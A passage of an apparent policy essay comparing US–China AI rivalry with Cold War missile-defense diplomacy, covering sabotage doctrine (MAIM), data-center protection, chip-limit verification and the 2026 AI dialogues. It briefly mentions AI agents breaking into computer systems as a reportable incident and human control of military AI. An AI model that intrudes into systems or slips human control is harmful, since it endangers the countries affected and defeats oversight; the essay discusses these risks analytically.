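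Sabotage may also do too little damage. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of a data center's chips at the start of a year-long training run, the run would take about six weeks longer, even if nobody replaced the chips. The company could also restore a damaged model from a backup.

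Leaders who greatly fear a rival's AI project could have reason to attack it even if the attack would probably fail. Suppose they think that falling under the rival's control would be 20 times as bad as the likely consequences of bombing its data centers. If bombing were certain to stop the project, it would be worth the risk once they thought they had more than a 5 percent chance of falling under the rival's control if they did nothing. If bombing had only a one-in-four chance of working, the threshold would be 20 percent. For a covert cyberattack with the same chance of working, but likely consequences only a tenth as bad, the threshold would be 2 percent.

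Leaders who reasoned this way would often sabotage a rival on slight suspicion when they had little to lose. MIRI reports roughly this pattern from two tabletop exercises on AI competition, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter a determined state, because giving up its AI program would leave it about as badly off as having the program sabotaged. They also feared that constant suspicion could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that early, limited sabotage would at least show what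 a state won't tolerate and push its rival toward safer methods.

They are probably right that the danger doesn't come from their proposal alone. But a doctrine that makes sabotage seem normal could make governments quicker to use it.

Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60 percent that China would then sabotage American AI effectively, and 60 percent that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. These are rough personal judgments, but Delaney finds the logic of sabotage strong.

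### Are data centers more like cities or silos?

MAIM works only if data centers remain vulnerable. Its proponents want them built far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and want states to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed for a similar reason. Kosygin found it perverse to leave cities undefended, and a government whose companies have spent billions on data centers may feel the same way about leaving those vulnerable.

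A missile shield could upset this balance too. Delaney notes that American defenses probably couldn't intercept every missile, so a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage electronics across the country and set AI development back by years. If Golden Dome could intercept them all, China would lose one of its most drastic ways of stopping an American AI project, along with much of its nuclear deterrent.

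Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would watch China's progress closely and avoid falling far behind. It would also disperse, harden and actively defend its data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favors making American AI more resilient over trying to win or slow the race.

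The disagreement is about what a data center is for. Protecting one that helps a country withstand an attack and hit back makes a crisis calmer, as protecting a missile silo does. But if a country might use the data center to develop a way to disarm its rival, protecting it removes the rival's last chance to prevent that. Mazarr can favor protection because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single breakthrough that disarms anyone. If he is wrong, well-protected data centers would be much more threatening.

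### Radars, data centers and chips

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years partly because a nationwide defense needed huge radars, which satellites could photograph under construction, years before the radars could operate. Nothing in AI is quite as easy to check as the building of those radars.

| What an agreement might limit | Can satellites see it? | Can an outsider tell what it is for? |
|---|---|---|
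| Missile-tracking radar | Yes | Largely, from where it stands and which way it faces |
| Data center | Yes | No, because it may train new models or serve ordinary customers |
| AI chips | No, but inspectors could count them at the factory | No |
| Algorithms | No | Only with access to the code |

Data centers resemble radars in size and cost, but satellite images do not show what the computers inside are doing. Limits may work better at chip factories, because a country that wants more advanced chips has to get them from a factory. MIRI recommends an agreement at this early stage, restricting either the production of advanced chips or the number a country can concentrate in data centers. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

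Better algorithms could weaken a limit on AI chips without anyone cheating. Suppose an agreement allows each project at most 50,000 chips because a dangerous system would need 100,000. If better algorithms halve that number every year, 50,000 chips are enough after one year and 12,500 after three, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. The ABM Treaty left future technologies to later talks, and 13 years after signing it, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about what it allowed.

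Both countries could also verify the treaty with satellites they already had. Verifying AI limits would require new tools, such as chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja call early work on these tools promising, while AI Frontiers warns that they may not be ready in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

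Verification can reveal cheating but cannot stop a country from leaving an agreement. The United States left the ABM Treaty openly, with six months' notice. That gave Russia plenty of time, because the Americans still needed years to build even a small defense. The same notice might be far too short for AI. A country that had kept its chips and researchers could restart a halted project immediately, and if recursive self-improvement takes only months, it might reach superintelligence before its rival could respond.

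### The US–China talks on AI

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not announced any limits on it. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called it an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that both described its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

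The planned US-China AI incident channel is the closest thing so far to advance notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it would probably cover AI agents that break into computer systems in either country (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other.

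Such a channel could keep a country from mistaking an accidental cyberattack for a deliberate one, especially if the attack affected nuclear command systems. Neither country would learn through it that the other had become able to find its submarines. Notice of large training runs would give more warning of such an advance, but it would reveal a model's size and not what the model could do. A nervous rival might also use that notice to decide when to attack.

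Trump and Xi went somewhat further when they met in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control.

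Applying this rule to missile defense could be expensive, because waiting even briefly for a human decision can greatly increase the number of interceptors needed in orbit. The American government could avoid that cost by deciding that firing interceptors isn't a major military operation, or that having a person switch the system on in advance is enough human involvement.

Neither the United States nor China has proposed sharing AI defenses, as Reagan offered to share his missile shield. An AI model is much easier to share than a missile shield, because the recipient needs only a copy and enough chips to run it. But the recipient could also use the model to search for the submarines of the country that shared it, and the United States depends on its submarines more than China does.

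More modest sharing seems possible. Mazarr suggests the two countries cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would include best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centers abroad. Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it may still buy because it is trying to make its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If it succeeds, Washington will be less able to estimate how many advanced chips China has, which would make a limit on them harder to check.

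Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Agreement on missile defense also came slowly. Johnson pressed Kosygin for talks in June 1967, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty almost five years later.
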